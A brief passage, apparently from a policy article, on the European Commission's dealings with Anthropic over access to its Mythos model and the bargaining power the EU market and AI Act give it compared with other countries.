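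The European Commission has been less deferential. In June it was negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, and by December it was preparing to investigate the company. It could do so because Anthropic also wants to sell its models in Europe. Most countries have neither a market that large nor a law like the AI Act, so they would have much less to bargain with if they lost access again.
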